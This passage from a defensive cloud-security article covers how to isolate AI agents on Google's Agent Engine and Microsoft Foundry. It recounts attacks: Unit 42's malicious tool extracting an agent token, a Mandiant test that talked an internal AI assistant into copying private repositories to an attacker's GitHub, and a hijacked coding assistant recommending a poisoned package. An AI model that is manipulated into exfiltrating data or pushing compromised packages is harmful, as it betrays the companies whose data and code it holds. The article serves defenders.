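Token binding would have stopped Unit 42's researchers from taking the token out of the agent and using it elsewhere. It would not stop hostile code from making the same calls from inside the runtime, where the certificate is. Instead of returning a token, a malicious tool could open a file and return its contents, so the attacker in the example still gets the sales reports. The other nine buckets are safe because the agent has no permission to read them, not because of token binding.

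The protection also depends on the private key staying in the runtime. If hostile code could copy the key along with the token and certificate, a thief could probably use them elsewhere until they expired.

An attacker can use an agent to copy sensitive data without stealing its token, as a Mandiant test showed. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant, which managed its code repositories, that it was taking part in an authorized security test. They gave it a token for a GitHub repository they controlled. Because GitHub was on the list of approved sites, the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal repositories there. It used its own permissions throughout, so binding its credentials to its runtime would have made no difference. Letting it read fewer repositories would have reduced the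 loss.

Developers can turn off token binding with a setting at deployment. Google strongly discourages this but offers the option for unusual cases, such as agents that have to share tokens. Because whoever deploys the agent controls the setting, binding offers little protection against a malicious insider.

Administrators can also undo the separation between agents, because Google lets them grant a role to every agent in a project or organization with one rule. Google suggests doing this for basic needs such as logging and model access, and granting access to data separately. If the company in the example gave all agents in the project access to both buckets, the sales agent could read the support agent's manuals again, and so could any agent deployed later. One of the roles Google suggests granting to all agents covers sessions and memory, so an administrator should check that it doesn't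 also give agents access to each other's conversations.

The broad rule is tempting because it grants permissions to all agents, including any replacements. Without it, if the company deletes the sales agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent has a new identity, and the administrator has to grant its permissions again.

### From test option to recommended setting

In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended agent identity for test environments only. Agent identity also conflicted with domain restricted sharing, a safeguard that limits which organizations' identities can receive access. Companies using that safeguard had to turn it off or write a special rule before they could grant an agent identity any permissions. These limitations may be why Google suggested a custom service account to Unit 42 instead.

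Hemrajani announced in April 2026 that agent identity was generally available for Agent Runtime, the new name for Agent Engine. Google's August instructions still used a beta version of its API, but they no longer included the advice to keep agent identity out of production. In late November 2026, the only limitation listed in Google's overview was that agent identities cannot hold certain older bucket roles.

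Customers still have to choose to give an agent its own identity. According to the June and August 2026 versions of the setup guide, agents use the default service agent unless configured otherwise, and Google Cloud's release notes from August to 23 November list no change. The deployment instructions also require the developer to select the unique identity option. *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes every agent as receiving a unique identity automatically on deployment, but this probably applies only to agents whose developers have selected that option. A company can check which identity a deployed agent runs under by looking up the agent through the API.

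Unit 42 reported that customers could not edit the OAuth scopes, and this doesn't appear to have changed. The August setup guide offers no setting for them, and the later release notes announce none. Unit 42's advice to restrict scopes to the minimum is therefore hard to follow on this service. Customers can still avoid giving an agent's account access to Gmail, Drive or Calendar data.

### Microsoft's default

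Microsoft Foundry, a competing platform, handles this differently for its hosted agents, which run a customer's own container. Microsoft automatically gives each hosted agent an identity. Without further grants, the agent can call models through its project and read and write session storage. Tools that use other storage or databases typically need a role on that resource.

On Foundry, the sales agent would therefore start with no access to the company's sales reports. The developer would probably discover this when the agent first failed to open one, and would have to ask for a role that grants access.

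In Foundry, too, agents can share an identity. Microsoft says in a May 2026 guide that all unpublished agents in a project use the same one, and tells customers to treat it as "a broader blast radius". Publishing an agent gives it a separate identity, and an administrator must then grant that identity its roles again. The guide does not fully match the June description of hosted agents, so a customer should check which identity an agent uses during development.

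According to the same guide, Foundry requests a token for a single service, such as Azure Storage, when an agent calls a tool. Someone who stole that token could not use it with the company's database service. The token that Unit 42 obtained on Agent Engine, by contrast, had scopes for many services.

### Who may create and update agents

Limiting who can deploy agents would have blocked an insider without permission to deploy, and it reduces the number of developer accounts worth stealing. The limit has to cover updates too, because Shparaga and Hasson needed only permission to update an existing agent. This limit would not stop a trusted developer from deploying a malicious agent by mistake.

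Deployment rights still matter after a company moves its agents to separate identities, because the default service agent keeps its role in the project. A developer could deploy a third agent without choosing an identity and read all ten buckets through it.

The company may not be able to disable the default account, because Google uses it to fetch the container image when a customer supplies one. The August setup guide tells these customers to grant the account read access to the project's container images. Any agent running under the default account would then have that access too.

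An organization policy that prohibited use of the default account would close this gap. Hemrajani says administrators can write custom policies for agents, but does not mention one that controls which identity an agent uses. Hemrajani's examples of standard policies restrict agents to certain regions and prevent them from creating public IP addresses.

### Deny policies, boundaries and network limits

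A deny policy blocks specific permissions for specific identities, even if a role grants them. A policy that stopped all agents from downloading stored files would prevent the copying that Unit 42 demonstrated, but it would also stop the sales agent from reading its reports. Deny policies are better suited to actions that no agent should ever take, such as deleting a bucket.

According to its comment, Google's sample policy stops agents from creating or deleting buckets, but the permissions it lists are for deleting buckets and creating IAM roles. Administrators who copy it would not stop agents from creating buckets.

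A principal access boundary limits which resources an identity can access, regardless of its roles. Google's example confines agents to one folder of projects. This would protect the company's other folders if someone granted an agent too much access. But all ten buckets are in the same project, so the boundary would not limit an agent to only some of them.

Network controls can make it harder to get data out. VPC Service Controls lets a company limit what data crosses a perimeter around its cloud resources. Since 9 September 2026, Agent Gateway has been able to apply those limits to agents' traffic if the company routes all of that traffic through its own private network. This could stop hostile code from sending files to an attacker's server, but it might not stop data from leaving through an approved site such as GitHub or in the agent's reply, which is how Unit 42's researchers got their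 token.

### Code review and monitoring

Unit 42 recommends that companies review an agent as strictly as any new production code and test it before release. A reviewer who read the source of Unit 42's agent would have had a good chance of noticing the malicious tool, because it requested credentials and returned them to the user, which few legitimate tools have a reason to do.

Malicious code in a package the agent depends on is harder to spot. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion at a software company where an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. Installing it led to the theft of the developer's GitHub tokens and the spread of a worm through about 100 internal repositories. An attacker with that much access could also alter the source code of a company's agents after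 review. Mandiant advises checking recommended packages against approved lists and cryptographic checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed.

Google also has tools for monitoring deployed agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Agent Threat Detection looks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, in which a compromised machine connects to an attacker and accepts commands. Agent Threat Detection might therefore have caught the remote access in Shparaga and Hasson's experiment, but Unit 42's tool did not need either kind of connection.

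Since June 2026, Google Cloud has also turned on tracing by default for newly deployed ADK agents. Traces could help an investigator work out which tool ran before an unusual request.

Separate identities also make the logs more useful. With agent identity, Google's logs show which agent made a request and, if it was acting on a user's behalf, which user. If the sales agent requested payroll files, IAM would deny the request, and the denial would be a good reason to investigate because that agent normally reads only sales reports.
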